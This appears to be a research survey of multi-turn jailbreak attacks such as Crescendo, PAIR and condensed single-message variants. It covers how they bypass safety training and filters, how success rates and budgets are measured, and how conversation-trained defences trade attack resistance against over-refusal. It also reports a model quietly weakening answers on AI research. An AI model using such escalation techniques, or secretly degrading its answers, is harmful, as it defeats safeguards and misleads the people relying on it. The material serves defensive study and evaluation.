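# Multi-turn jailbreak attacks and their transfer between open-weight and API-deployed language models

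## What multi-turn jailbreaks are and where safeguards sit

A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get a language model to produce content its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attack over several messages or attempts. Researchers have studied such attacks since at least 2023, both on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on API models, which users can reach only through an application programming interface (API) to the provider's servers. Studies often report results for both kinds of model in one table, although what the attacker can do and which safeguards are in place differ greatly between them.

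Official definitions of a jailbreak differ slightly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines it by the attacker's aim, so it includes any prompting by which a user tries to get around the limits on what a model may produce. Microsoft (2024) defines it by effect, as a technique that can make guardrails fail. Under NIST's definition a failed attempt still counts, which is one reason studies need a separate measure of success. In both definitions the attacker is the user, which distinguishes jailbreaks from indirect prompt injection, where a third party hides instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads for an innocent user.

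A jailbreak gets a model to write something it is able to write but has been trained to refuse. This is possible because models acquire harmful knowledge before safety training, which leaves most of it in place. A model first learns from enormous amounts of text, some of which contains harmful knowledge. Developers then show it examples of good answers and reward the kinds of answer that human raters preferred, including refusals of harmful requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that developers find it hard to remove knowledge once a model has absorbed it.

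### Escalation in one conversation, refinement over many attempts

The label "multi-turn" covers two quite different procedures.

Crescendo is the standard example of escalation within a single conversation. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced it at Microsoft in 2024 in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker starts with questions that look harmless and gradually approaches the forbidden goal, building on the model's own answers. Microsoft said in an account written for defenders that the attack usually takes fewer than ten turns.

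PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), is the standard example of iterative refinement, which means revising a failed attempt based on the reply and trying again. One language model, the attacker, writes and revises the prompts sent to another, the target. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the PAIR work, reports successes within twenty queries. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), introduced two months after PAIR in *Tree of Attacks* (2023), tries several revisions at each step and drops the weak ones. PAIR's inventors listed multi-turn conversations as future work, so they did not regard their own method as conversational. Later writers who put PAIR and Crescendo in the same category are grouping them by the number of messages sent.

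A small piece of notation makes the difference exact. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks under equal conditions, write one exchange as

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

Here $M$ is the target model, $q_t$ is the message the attacker sends at turn $t$, and $r_t$ is the model's reply. $H_{t-1}$ is the history of earlier messages, each paired with its reply, and the vertical bar means "given". The history is empty at turn 1. By turn 5, the reply depends on the new message, the attacker's four earlier messages and the model's own four earlier replies.

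Crescendo works through the conversation history $H$, which grows with each turn. PAIR sends every prompt to the target in a new conversation, so $H$ is still empty on the twentieth attempt. The attacker keeps a growing record of what failed, but the target never sees it.

A filter that reads only $q_t$ can miss an escalating conversation in which no single message looks dangerous, as Microsoft found with Crescendo. A filter that also reads $H_{t-1}$ has access to the whole pattern. Reading the history does not help against PAIR, because its prompts arrive with no conversation history. Twenty failed attempts show up only in the account's logs, so only someone who keeps those logs can detect them.

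Real attacks often mix the two procedures. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that hold a conversation but can also retry a turn, go back to an earlier one or start over. A "ten-turn attack" may therefore involve sending the target far more than ten messages.

### Four access settings

Safety training is part of the model's parameters, so every copy of the model includes it. The other safeguards are separate software or company procedures, and whoever runs the model decides whether to keep them on. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* warns that a successful jailbreak can defeat most or all of the guardrails that training put into a model, which leaves the other safeguards to catch what gets through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that systems combining a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and other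 monitors are increasingly common.

NIST distinguishes attackers with query access, who can only send requests, from attackers with model control, who can alter the parameters. This is a little too coarse for interpreting jailbreak studies, because query access includes anything from a bare model to a heavily guarded product. Most studies use one of four settings.

| Setting | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can change | Safeguards present |
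|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the user's hands | Everything inside the model, including the probability of each next word | Everything, including the parameters | Safety training, until the user alters it; filters only if the user wants them |
| API with no known extra filter | Replies, sometimes with word probabilities | Messages, usually the system instructions and some generation settings | Safety training, plus any checks the provider has not made known |
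| API with provider filters | Replies, and often a notice when a filter acts | As above, and sometimes the filter thresholds | Safety training, input and output filters, provider monitoring |
| Finished product | What the product displays | The user's own messages and files | All of these, plus the product's own instructions and account checks |

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. Developers may publish a filter with the model, but Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial for the user to disable. When users run the model themselves, no provider monitors their conversations or closes their accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary. Tse and colleagues add that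 running and retraining the very largest open-weight models takes serious computing power and expertise, so mainly well-resourced actors can do this with frontier models.

Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. A jailbreak that works on a downloaded copy will keep working on it regardless of what the developer releases later.

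A study may give its attacker less access than a real attacker would have. Zhang and colleagues attack open-weight and proprietary models under the same black-box rule, in which the attacker can only send and read text and has no access to parameters, word probabilities, safety classifiers or system instructions. This makes the comparison between models fair, but it also means that their results for open-weight models probably understate what someone with the weights could do.

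With **an API with no known extra filter**, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and the attacker sends messages and reads replies. This setting also includes open-weight models that a researcher reaches through a hosting company instead of running them. Some providers let customers retrain a model through the API, which NIST counts as a form of model control, so this setting is not fully separate from possessing the weights.

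The qualifier "no known" is needed because a user cannot confirm from outside that nothing else is running. For example, according to Google's *Safety settings*, the Gemini API's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but built-in protections against certain core harms always apply and customers cannot remove them. A researcher who tests one of these models with the default settings may therefore wrongly report that it had no filters.

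A provider can also apply a safeguard without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a 319-page system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), which disclosed that the model would quietly weaken its answers to requests about frontier AI development. Willison reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible. The safeguard covered AI research, not the weapons or crime requests in most jailbreak tests, but an outside tester who encountered a similar hidden safeguard would have recorded a poor answer and attributed it to the model itself.

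In an API with provider filters, an input filter screens the message before the model answers, and an output filter screens the reply before the user gets it. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes both stages. A blocked prompt produces no reply, while for a blocked reply the service clears the text already generated. Microsoft applies filters to prompts and replies by default on its Azure OpenAI service, where customers can reconfigure them. Two teams that send identical messages to Google and Azure, both on default settings, could therefore be testing rather different filter setups.

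Both companies return an error that gives a reason for the block, which lets researchers distinguish a refusal by the model from a block by a filter. Studies that record both as "attack failed" lose this information. Anthropic's arrangement is harder to interpret. Automated classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Anthropic says that a less capable model may answer a flagged request in Fable's place. A tester who misses the notice of this switch can score the wrong model.

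A finished product, such as a chatbot or an assistant inside an office program, adds instructions written by its maker, which the user normally cannot see, and ties each conversation to an account. According to NIST, this allows the maker to log activity, verify identity, cap the number of queries and ban users whose intentions look malicious. An API provider can also apply such measures to people using products that other companies have built. OpenAI lets developers attach an identifier to each of their end users and can block that identifier, and the developer's whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. For suspicious cybersecurity traffic, OpenAI may suspend only the individual user if the developer supplies identifiers, or everyone in the organisation if it does not.

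Some of these safeguards act after the reply is sent. OpenAI lists its layers as the model's trained refusals, system-level classifiers, offline detection and threat disruption. Offline detection will not lower the attack success rate in a test that ends when the reply arrives, but it may well stop a real attacker who needs to come back the next day.

A deployed system is the model together with everything around it, and one model can be part of several such systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as configurations of one model, released with different levels of safeguards. An attack's success rate on Fable 5.1 in biology or cybersecurity, where its additional safeguards apply, would be a poor guide to its success rate on Mythos 5.1.

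### How to read a success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a written rule or another language model, and it may evaluate only the last reply or the whole conversation. The search budget is the number of turns, retries and restarts the attacker may use. These choices can change the ASR substantially.

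Suppose a restaurant chain configures a cooking assistant never to reveal its 50 house recipes. A tester tries to extract each recipe in four separate conversations of up to six messages, making all four attempts even if an early one works, for a total of 200 conversations. The judge finds a recipe in 30 of them, but those 30 cover only 20 different recipes because the assistant revealed some more than once. The attack success rate (ASR) is 15% by attempt (30/200) and 40% by goal (20/50). If only the first conversation about each recipe had counted, and 8 of those had worked, the rate by goal would have been 16%. A stricter judge who insists on correct quantities might accept only 12 of the 20 recipes, which would lower the 40% to 24% without any change to the assistant.

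Zhang and colleagues calculate ASR per goal, as the percentage of 159 harmful behaviours for which the target gives a reply that the judge accepts. Success rates also depend on the number of attempts allowed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in a November update, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half with 10 attempts, a figure that would be close to meaningless without the number of attempts. It appears beside figures on prompt injection, so it does not measure multi-turn jailbreaks.

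An attack transfers when it is found on one model, the source, and also succeeds on another, the target. For example, the tester could take one successful conversation for each of the 20 recipes and send the same messages to a second chain's assistant, which guards the same recipes. If that assistant reveals five of them, the transfer rate is 25% of the attacks that worked on the source, or 10% of all 50 goals, and a paper could report either figure. NIST distinguishes transfer from universality, which is about how many different requests one attack works for. A universal jailbreak is a single approach that succeeds on most harmful requests in a domain, but it may work on only one model.

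Testing transfer is harder with conversations than with single prompts because the second assistant gives its own replies. From turn 2 onwards, $H_{t-1}$ is no longer the history the tester's messages were written for, and a follow-up question may refer to something the second assistant never wrote. The tester can replay the old messages to measure whether a particular conversation transfers, or let the attacker adapt to the new replies to measure whether the method transfers. Adapting involves additional search against the target, so the result is partly a new attack.

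## Studies of model internals and conversation format

A model may refuse a request made outright but fulfil it at the end of a conversation. The usual explanation is that developers teach refusal mainly with single prompts, and no message in an escalating conversation looks much like those prompts. If so, the conversation should cause a measurable change inside the model, and safety training on conversations should remove much of the weakness. Researchers have tested both predictions, as well as whether the same words would work in one long message.

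### Probes inside two versions of Llama

Microsoft's *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) is the closest look at a model's internals. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues ran Crescendo against the ordinary release of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and against a version with an added defence called circuit breakers.

Circuit breakers act on a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token (a word or part of a word). Training changes the model until its representations of a set of harmful examples are at right angles to those of a frozen copy of the original model, while its representations of harmless text stay roughly the same. If the trained model begins a harmful answer, its representations no longer support a sensible continuation, and the output can become gibberish.

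In the original report on circuit breakers, single-turn attacks that were not in the training data had an average success rate of 3.8%. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an ordinary model and one with circuit breakers on ten harmful goals that both refuse when asked directly. They automated 20 Crescendo attacks per goal on each model, using one language model to write the attacker's messages and another to judge the results. The judge classified 64.2% of attacks on the ordinary model as successful, and 54.2% on the model with circuit breakers.

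The gap between 3.8% and 54.2% is large, but the figures are only loosely comparable because they come from different teams with different goals and judges. Crescendo's attacker could also back up and try again after a refusal. The Microsoft study allows a more reliable comparison, since it used the same goals, attacker and judge with and without circuit breakers, which lowered Crescendo's success rate by only ten percentage points. Even these numbers are rough, because some runs seem to be missing. The rates for individual goals are not multiples of 5%, as 20 runs would give, and the lowest, 7.1%, would fit one success in 14. The team also found that the automated judge did not always apply their definition of success, so they carried out by hand the five attacks they studied in depth.

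To find out what the conversation changed, they trained probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal representation as input and predicts some property of the text. The procedure went as follows:

1. The team took 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless pairs of prompt and answer, all single-turn, from the data behind circuit breakers.
2. They ran each pair through the model and recorded the 4,096 numbers that represented each token of the answer at one chosen layer.
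3. They trained a small neural network on 80% of these tokens to tell the harmful set from the harmless one. On the remaining 20% it was right at least 99.7% of the time for both models.
4. They took the final harmful answer from a successful Crescendo conversation and measured what share of its tokens the probe labelled harmful, first with only the last user message in front of it and then with more and more of the earlier conversation.

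The final reply $r_n$ stays fixed while the history grows from empty to the full $H_{n-1}$, so any change in the probe's output must come from the history.

In both models, the probe labelled fewer of the answer's tokens harmful as the conversation history grew. The biggest drop usually came with the first added exchange, although one of the five conversations was an exception. The probe labelled most of the answer harmless when it followed the conversation that had produced it, but the share labelled harmful rose sharply when the team replaced that conversation with the plain harmful request.

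Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model's internal state stays in a region associated with harmless text because no single Crescendo message contains explicitly harmful content. By the last turn, the conversation contains everything needed for the harmful answer, but the state has not moved to where refusal would normally start. This would also explain why circuit breakers, which were trained on single-turn examples, do so little against Crescendo.

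It is less certain that the probe measures harmfulness, as the team acknowledges. A probe trained on single exchanges may react to length or conversational style instead. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similar problem at Google, where probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. The Microsoft team did not test the same answer after an equally long but harmless conversation, which would help separate the two explanations. *ALTSTEER* (2026) provides a partial check. It reports that an internal signal related to refusal fired on 93.0% of openly harmful prompts presented alone, and on 89.5% when one harmless exchange on a related topic came first. The extra context changed little, but it was only one exchange, and the signal concerned the request rather than the answer.

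*TrajGuard* (2026) describes a different pattern in jailbreaks on three models. The internal state began near the harmless region at the end of the prompt and drifted towards the harmful region as the model wrote its answer. These attacks were not specifically multi-turn, but a single percentage for a whole answer, like the one Bullwinkel and colleagues report, could hide such a drift. If the drift also occurs in multi-turn attacks, a monitor that checks throughout the answer might catch an attack that looked harmless at the start.

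The Microsoft result is based on five conversations, one attack method and one small model family. It is good evidence that conversation history changes how these models represent an answer, but it does not establish that this change causes the model to comply.

Earlier turns in a conversation do not always make a model more compliant. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 60 requests for a contested opinion, such as which institution of a certain kind deserves a particular criticism. Asking a harmless factual question first lowered compliance on all nine, by between 3.7 and 34.5 percentage points. When the model had just refused a more extreme version of the request, compliance rose on four Anthropic models, most of all on Opus 5 (from 29.3% to 65.8%). It fell by 15.5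 to 23 points on three others, including Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, and hardly changed on the remaining two. These requests are much milder than those in jailbreak tests, but the results are evidence that not every conversation history makes a model less likely to refuse, so Crescendo probably works because of what its earlier turns contain.

### The same attack in one message

If an attack depends on the content of the conversation history, it should still work when the whole conversation is pasted into a single message. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this with their five conversations, including the model's earlier replies in the pasted text. The probe results were almost identical to those for the real dialogue, and four of the five attacks still worked on the model with circuit breakers. The markers that show who wrote each turn seemed to make almost no difference.

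The team also blocked the influence of the model's earlier replies on its final answer. In some conversations the probe then labelled more of the answer harmful, and in others little changed. A model's earlier replies can therefore contribute to an attack, but in some cases the user's messages seem to account for most of the effect.

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, took 537 conversations in which human red-teamers had succeeded, removed the model's replies, and rewrote the user's messages from each conversation as a single structured prompt. They call this method M2S (multi-turn to single-turn). They tested three fixed layouts for the prompt, comparing each with the original conversations on four models. The single prompt had a higher success rate in six of the twelve comparisons and a lower one in the other six, with differences ranging from 7.8 percentage points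 below the conversation to 14.3 above.

The paper's stronger claim, that condensed prompts beat conversations on every model, depends on taking the best of the three layouts each time, which gives the condensed attack three attempts to the conversation's one. The judge also scored only the last reply of each conversation, but the whole answer to a condensed prompt, which covers every step. Counting only responses that received the judge's maximum harm score, condensed prompts did worse than conversations in ten of the twelve comparisons.

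Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, report a much larger effect of format. They used an automated search to write dialogues for 50 harmful goals, inventing both the user's and the model's turns. They then sent the attacks to four open-weight models in three formats and had a judge score the replies for harm from 0 to 5. With scores of 4 or 5 counted as success, the final request alone succeeded for 37.5% of goals on average, the whole dialogue as text in one message for 73.5%, and the structured dialogue for 97.5%. When only scores of 5 counted, the rates were 9.0%, 29.0% and 90.0%. They conclude that the dialogue structure itself makes the attack more effective, because refusing at the end would be inconsistent with earlier replies that appear to be the model's own.

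| Study | What the single message contains | Success as a dialogue | Success as one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Both sides of a real conversation | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Ha and colleagues | The user's messages only | 67.0% to 88.5%, by model | 59.2% to 88.8%, by model and layout |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | Both sides of an invented conversation | 97.5% on average | 73.5% on average |

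Some of the gap in the last row probably comes from how the team found their attacks. The search made up to 100 attempts per goal, guided by the judge's scores. All of them were dialogues, so the single message was a new input that the search had never tuned. The target models ran deterministically, so a successful dialogue had little chance of failing when sent again. At scores of 4 or 5, the dialogue results in the format comparison are identical to the search's own final results on all four models.

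An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose format makes no difference, and every attempt has a 3% chance of success in either format. A search of 100 attempts will find a working dialogue for about 95% of goals, since

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95$$

These attacks succeed 95% of the time when sent again as dialogues. If success in one format is unrelated to success in the other, they succeed only 3% of the time as single messages. In reality the two must be related, because the text is the same, so the bias in the real study is surely smaller, though it still favours the dialogue format.

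The conflict with the Microsoft study also shrinks when single-message success is measured relative to dialogue success in both studies. Bullwinkel and colleagues started with attacks that had worked as dialogues, and 80% of them still worked when pasted into one message. In the data from Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, the single-message success rate is about 75% of the dialogue rate (73.5 divided by 97.5). The difference between those figures is not meaningful because the Microsoft study included only five conversations.

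The disagreement is harder to dismiss at the highest level of harm. The single-message rate of Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues is only about a third of the dialogue rate at that level, and the condensed prompts of Ha and colleagues usually fell short as well. The dialogue format may matter more for getting a complete answer than for getting past a refusal. Condensed prompts may fall short because the model has to answer every step in one reply and may give less detail on each. Selection may also inflate the gap in the newer study, because its search rewarded high scores in dialogue format.

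The 37.5% success rate for "direct" requests overstates what simply asking would achieve, apparently because the final message of each dialogue kept some of the attack's framing. These requests succeeded 48% of the time against gpt-oss-120B, one of the four models, but the benchmark's plain requests had a 0% success rate against it elsewhere in the same paper.

Attacks with invented replies work only through an interface that accepts turns labelled as the model's own. Anyone running an open-weight model has such an interface, and so do users of some commercial APIs, which the team used for their transfer tests. A chat product that accepts only the user's messages does not provide one.

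An attack's effectiveness seems to come mostly from its text. The dialogue format seems to add some, but nobody has cleanly measured how much. A fair test would run separate searches for attacks in each format, with both searches the same size. Defenders can already use the overlap between formats. *Defensive M2S* (2026) trains guard models, which screen conversations for harmful content, on condensed conversations.

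### Training on conversations

If models fail in multi-turn conversations because their safety training contained too few of them, adding more should help. *X-Teaming* (2025) introduced XGuard-Train, a dataset of 30,000 attack conversations from an automated attacker, with refusals in place of the harmful replies. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on about 14,000 of these conversations mixed with general data, the same attacker succeeded 22.6% of the time, according to the paper's text, compared with 80.5% against a model trained on the general data alone. The results table gives 52.2% for the trained model, with a larger search budget.

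Training on conversations from SafeMTData, an older dataset from the ActorAttack project, made a model much more resistant to one style of attack than to another. ActorAttack succeeded only 8.9% of the time against the trained model. The X-Teaming attacker succeeded 49.1% of the time according to the text, and 93.7% with the larger budget.

*MTSA* (2025) tries to avoid this by training an attacker and a target against each other over three rounds, so that the target is repeatedly exposed to new attacks. The success rate of its strongest attacker against Zephyr-7B fell from 74.5% to 23.5%. Success rates also fell for two attacks not used in the training, from 43.5% to 12.5% for ActorAttack and from 57.5% to 19.5% for Red Queen. The effect on helpfulness is unclear, because the text reports a 5.62% increase in wrongly refused requests but the results table shows an improvement on XSTest, a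 standard set of safe prompts that sound dangerous.

A re-test by another team is more informative because it tests several defences against the same seven multi-turn attacks. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with earlier ones on Llama-3.1-8B, using 120 harmful goals. The method makes the model reason about the whole conversation before each reply. The model lists signs of manipulation, considers both a harmless and a hostile reading of the user's intent, then answers fully, answers cautiously or declines. Its training data included 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects to discourage needless refusals.

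| Defence on Llama-3.1-8B | Main idea of the training | Average attack success, by goal | Harmless prompts fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| X-Guard (from XGuard-Train) | Refusals in attack conversations | 44.4% | 87.5% |
| Red-Queen-Guard | Preferred answers in attack conversations | 37.5% | 78.8% |
| STAIR | Safety reasoning about individual prompts | 31.4% | 53.1% |
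| TRACE | Reasoning about the whole conversation | 14.5% | 93.3% |

These results partly support the prediction. Both of the older conversation-trained defences roughly halved the attack success rate but also refused more harmless prompts, and neither came close to closing the gap. Against the X-Teaming attack, X-Guard still failed for 58.3% of goals, which is closer to the 52.2% in the table of the paper that introduced it than to the 22.6% in that paper's text. STAIR, which does not focus on conversations, resisted attacks better than both, but it failed to fully answer nearly half the harmless prompts. A low attack success rate alone is therefore poor evidence that a model recognises multi-turn attacks, since a model that refuses more of everything will also have a low rate.

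TRACE combines low attack success with normal helpfulness, but its creators ran the comparison and used five of the seven attacks to produce its training conversations, though with different harmful goals. The two attacks not used in training succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time against TRACE, compared with 80.8% and 48.3% against the model without a defence. The same method lowered the average attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%.

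A different method, also called *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests that training may not need to include conversations. Li, Li and colleagues trained five open-weight models on only 400 single-prompt examples and tested them with seven sets of multi-turn attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attacks' average success rate fell from about 59.9% to 27.1%. The training method mattered a great deal, since five of seven existing methods given the same examples left Llama more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks than before.

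One method compares the model with a copy that has had its tendency to refuse removed. In each safe example answer, it gives extra weight to tokens that lead into text on which the two models differ, so the opening words of a refusal are weighted according to what follows them. In harmful example answers, it targets likely alternatives as well as the exact words shown, since a model that has learned to avoid only one wording may switch to another.

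The accompanying mathematics sets out when single-prompt training should carry over. Let $Q(c)$ be the probability that the next token is unsafe at a point $c$ in a conversation, and pair $c$ with a point in a training example that has the same harmful intent. Suppose training reduces the unsafe probability at the training point by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta}$. Suppose also that moving between the two points changes the probability by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, both before and after training. Then

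$$Q_{\text{new}}(c) \le e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta}\,Q_{\text{base}}(c)$$

where "base" and "new" refer to the model before and after training. The mismatch $\varepsilon$ counts twice because the argument has to cross from the conversation to the training example and back. If training cuts the unsafe probability 20-fold and the mismatch is at most twofold, the conversation gets at least a fivefold reduction (20 divided by 2 × 2). With a fivefold mismatch, the formula guarantees nothing, since 5 × 5 is more than 20. This gives a more precise version of the usual explanation. Training on single prompts can protect conversations, provided that the effect is strong enough to survive the change of context.

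The improvement Li and colleagues reported came with more wrong refusals. With the default setting, their Llama model refused 17.23% of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 5.48% for the original model. A gentler setting lowered this to 12.15%, with average attack success at 31.32%. Protection was also uneven, and the X-Teaming attack still succeeded 76.73% of the time on Qwen-3.5-9B. The two TRACE papers cannot be ranked by their averages because they use different sets of attacks. Even the original Llama-3.1-8B averages 59.9% in one and 74.9% in the other.

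Miah and colleagues measured wrong refusals on single prompts, as did Li and colleagues, although the defences are meant for conversations. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) notes that studies of excessive refusal usually report overall rates without following how refusals develop over a conversation. Single prompts may well understate the problem. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested four models on 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each and found that wrong refusals became more common as the turns accumulated. It is some reassurance that Miah and colleagues' own model flagged signs of manipulation in almost no turns of harmless conversations. A harder test would be a long, harmless conversation about a sensitive subject, such as a nurse asking a series of questions about overdoses.

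## Controlled experiments on attempts and search budgets

Extra attempts raise almost any attack success rate (ASR), so a reported ASR partly measures how long the attacker kept trying. X-Teaming, for example, reported higher figures with a larger search budget. Several teams have tried to separate the effect of persistence from the quality of the attack, either by giving every attack the same budget or by tracking success as the budget grows.

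### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each try at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, so that one result does not affect the next. All $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, which gives

$$P(\text{success within } k \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1$, an attacker who makes ten tries succeeds 65% of the time.

This formula applies to a single goal. A benchmark averages over many goals, and the average $p$ is not enough to predict the success rate over repeated tries. Suppose $p = 0.2$ for half the goals and $p = 0$ for the other half. The mean is still 0.1, but ten tries now succeed on 89% of the first half and none of the second, or 45% overall.

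| Tries per goal | Success if every goal has $p = 0.1$ | Success if half have $p = 0.2$ and half have $p = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 50% |

A team that tries each goal once cannot tell these two cases apart. For a given mean success rate per try, differences in difficulty between goals can only lower the success rate over repeated tries, so putting the mean into the formula will tend to overestimate it.

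Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found the same effect in real models. They sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models under 49 generation settings and collected 49 replies per prompt under each. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose as replies became more random. Greater randomness made success less likely on many prompts, but it raised the chance on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and a small chance per try becomes much larger over 49 tries.

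Estimating $p$ separately for each goal and applying the formula goal by goal tends to err in the other direction. A goal with no successes in 100 tries gets an estimate of zero, so the forecast treats it as unreachable at any budget, although its true $p$ might be 0.001. At that rate, 1,000 tries would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured this error. They used 100 tries per goal to forecast the success rate at 1,000, for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The goal-by-goal forecast missed by 12.0 percentage points on average. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, it predicted 65.4%, but the actual rate was 88.0%.

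Their own method missed by only 1.7 points on average. It estimates how success probabilities are spread across goals, including the goals that have not yet yielded a success. If $F_n$ is the share of goals still unreached after $n$ tries, the forecast for a larger number $N$ is

$$F_N \approx F_n\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ depends on how many very hard goals there are. With $\alpha = 0.4$, ten times as many tries leave about 40% of the previously unreached goals still unreached. If 40% of goals had survived 100 tries, about 16% would survive 1,000.

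The average follows this slow curve even though the chance of failure on each goal shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using data from repeated attacks on 159 harmful prompts. The attack soon succeeds on the easy goals, so a small group of very hard ones determines how the average behaves from then on. Llama 3 8B had no such group, since the attack succeeded on every prompt within its budget, and the model's average rose faster than the slow curve.

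In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that $\alpha$ is constant. In Biroli's model, the exponent gradually rises with the number of attempts, and a small test set can distort the end of the curve because it contains so few hard prompts. The model was fitted to at most 100 variations of each prompt and predicted results at 10,000. Both forecasting methods fit their own data well, but they make different assumptions about the hardest goals, where a small test provides the least information. Neither was designed for iterative refinement, where each attempt depends on the last.

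### Comparisons with unequal budgets

Published comparisons have sometimes given one attack hundreds of times as many attempts as another. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a result in which the Generation Exploitation attack scored 89% on a Llama 2 model and the GCG attack scored 31%. Generation Exploitation's score was based on the best of 392 replies per goal, while GCG's was based on one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

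A fairer baseline is to send the plain request as many times as the attack is tried. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, using 50 harmful requests and Llama 2 7B, an old and small open-weight model. With one reply per request, none of their three judges found a success. With 100 replies per request and no jailbreak, the strictest judge found at least one success for 50% of requests, and an informal check by hand found about 42%. A jailbreak that succeeded on 50% of these requests in 100 tries would therefore have done no better than repeating the plain request.

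The most lenient judge, which checked only that stock refusal phrases were absent, gave a success rate of 100%. Repeated attempts make a judging error more likely, as well as a real success. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies, independently each time, 100 failed replies per goal will produce at least one false success for about 63% of goals.

Budgets can also change which attack looks best. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 published attacks on 200 harmful requests and counted every call to the target model. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which sends random variations of the request. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. A success rate at one budget is therefore not enough to rank them.

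### MT-JailBench

MT-JailBench, which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2026, is the most thorough controlled comparison of multi-turn attacks. They rebuilt five published attacks in one framework: Crescendo, X-Teaming, Chain of Attack (CoA), Foot-in-the-Door (FITD) and ActorBreaker. The 159 harmful behaviours came from HarmBench, a standard set of test requests. The four main targets were the API models GPT-4o and GPT-5 and the open-weight models Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B.

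The study measures effort in interactions. Each interaction consists of writing a message to the target, receiving its reply, judging that reply and deciding what to do next. Under the larger budget, each attack ran in its original configuration, with up to 50 interactions per goal. Under the smaller budget, each attack was limited to 10 interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

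Zhang and colleagues also varied the judging. Two of their judges give a yes-or-no verdict and come from the CoA and FITD projects. The third scores harmfulness on a five-point scale. The team compared each attack's success rate under its own judge with the rate when all three judges had to agree. The results for GPT-4o show how much each choice matters:

| Attack on GPT-4o | Larger budget, own judge | Smaller budget, own judge | Larger budget, all three judges | Smaller budget, all three judges |
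|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

ActorBreaker's success rate fell from 64.8% to 30.8% under the smaller budget. It normally recovers from failure by starting again with a different approach, which the limit prevented. X-Teaming also relies on restarts, and CoA relies on going back to earlier turns. Both succeeded less often on all four targets. FITD barely needed the extra interactions, but its success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree.

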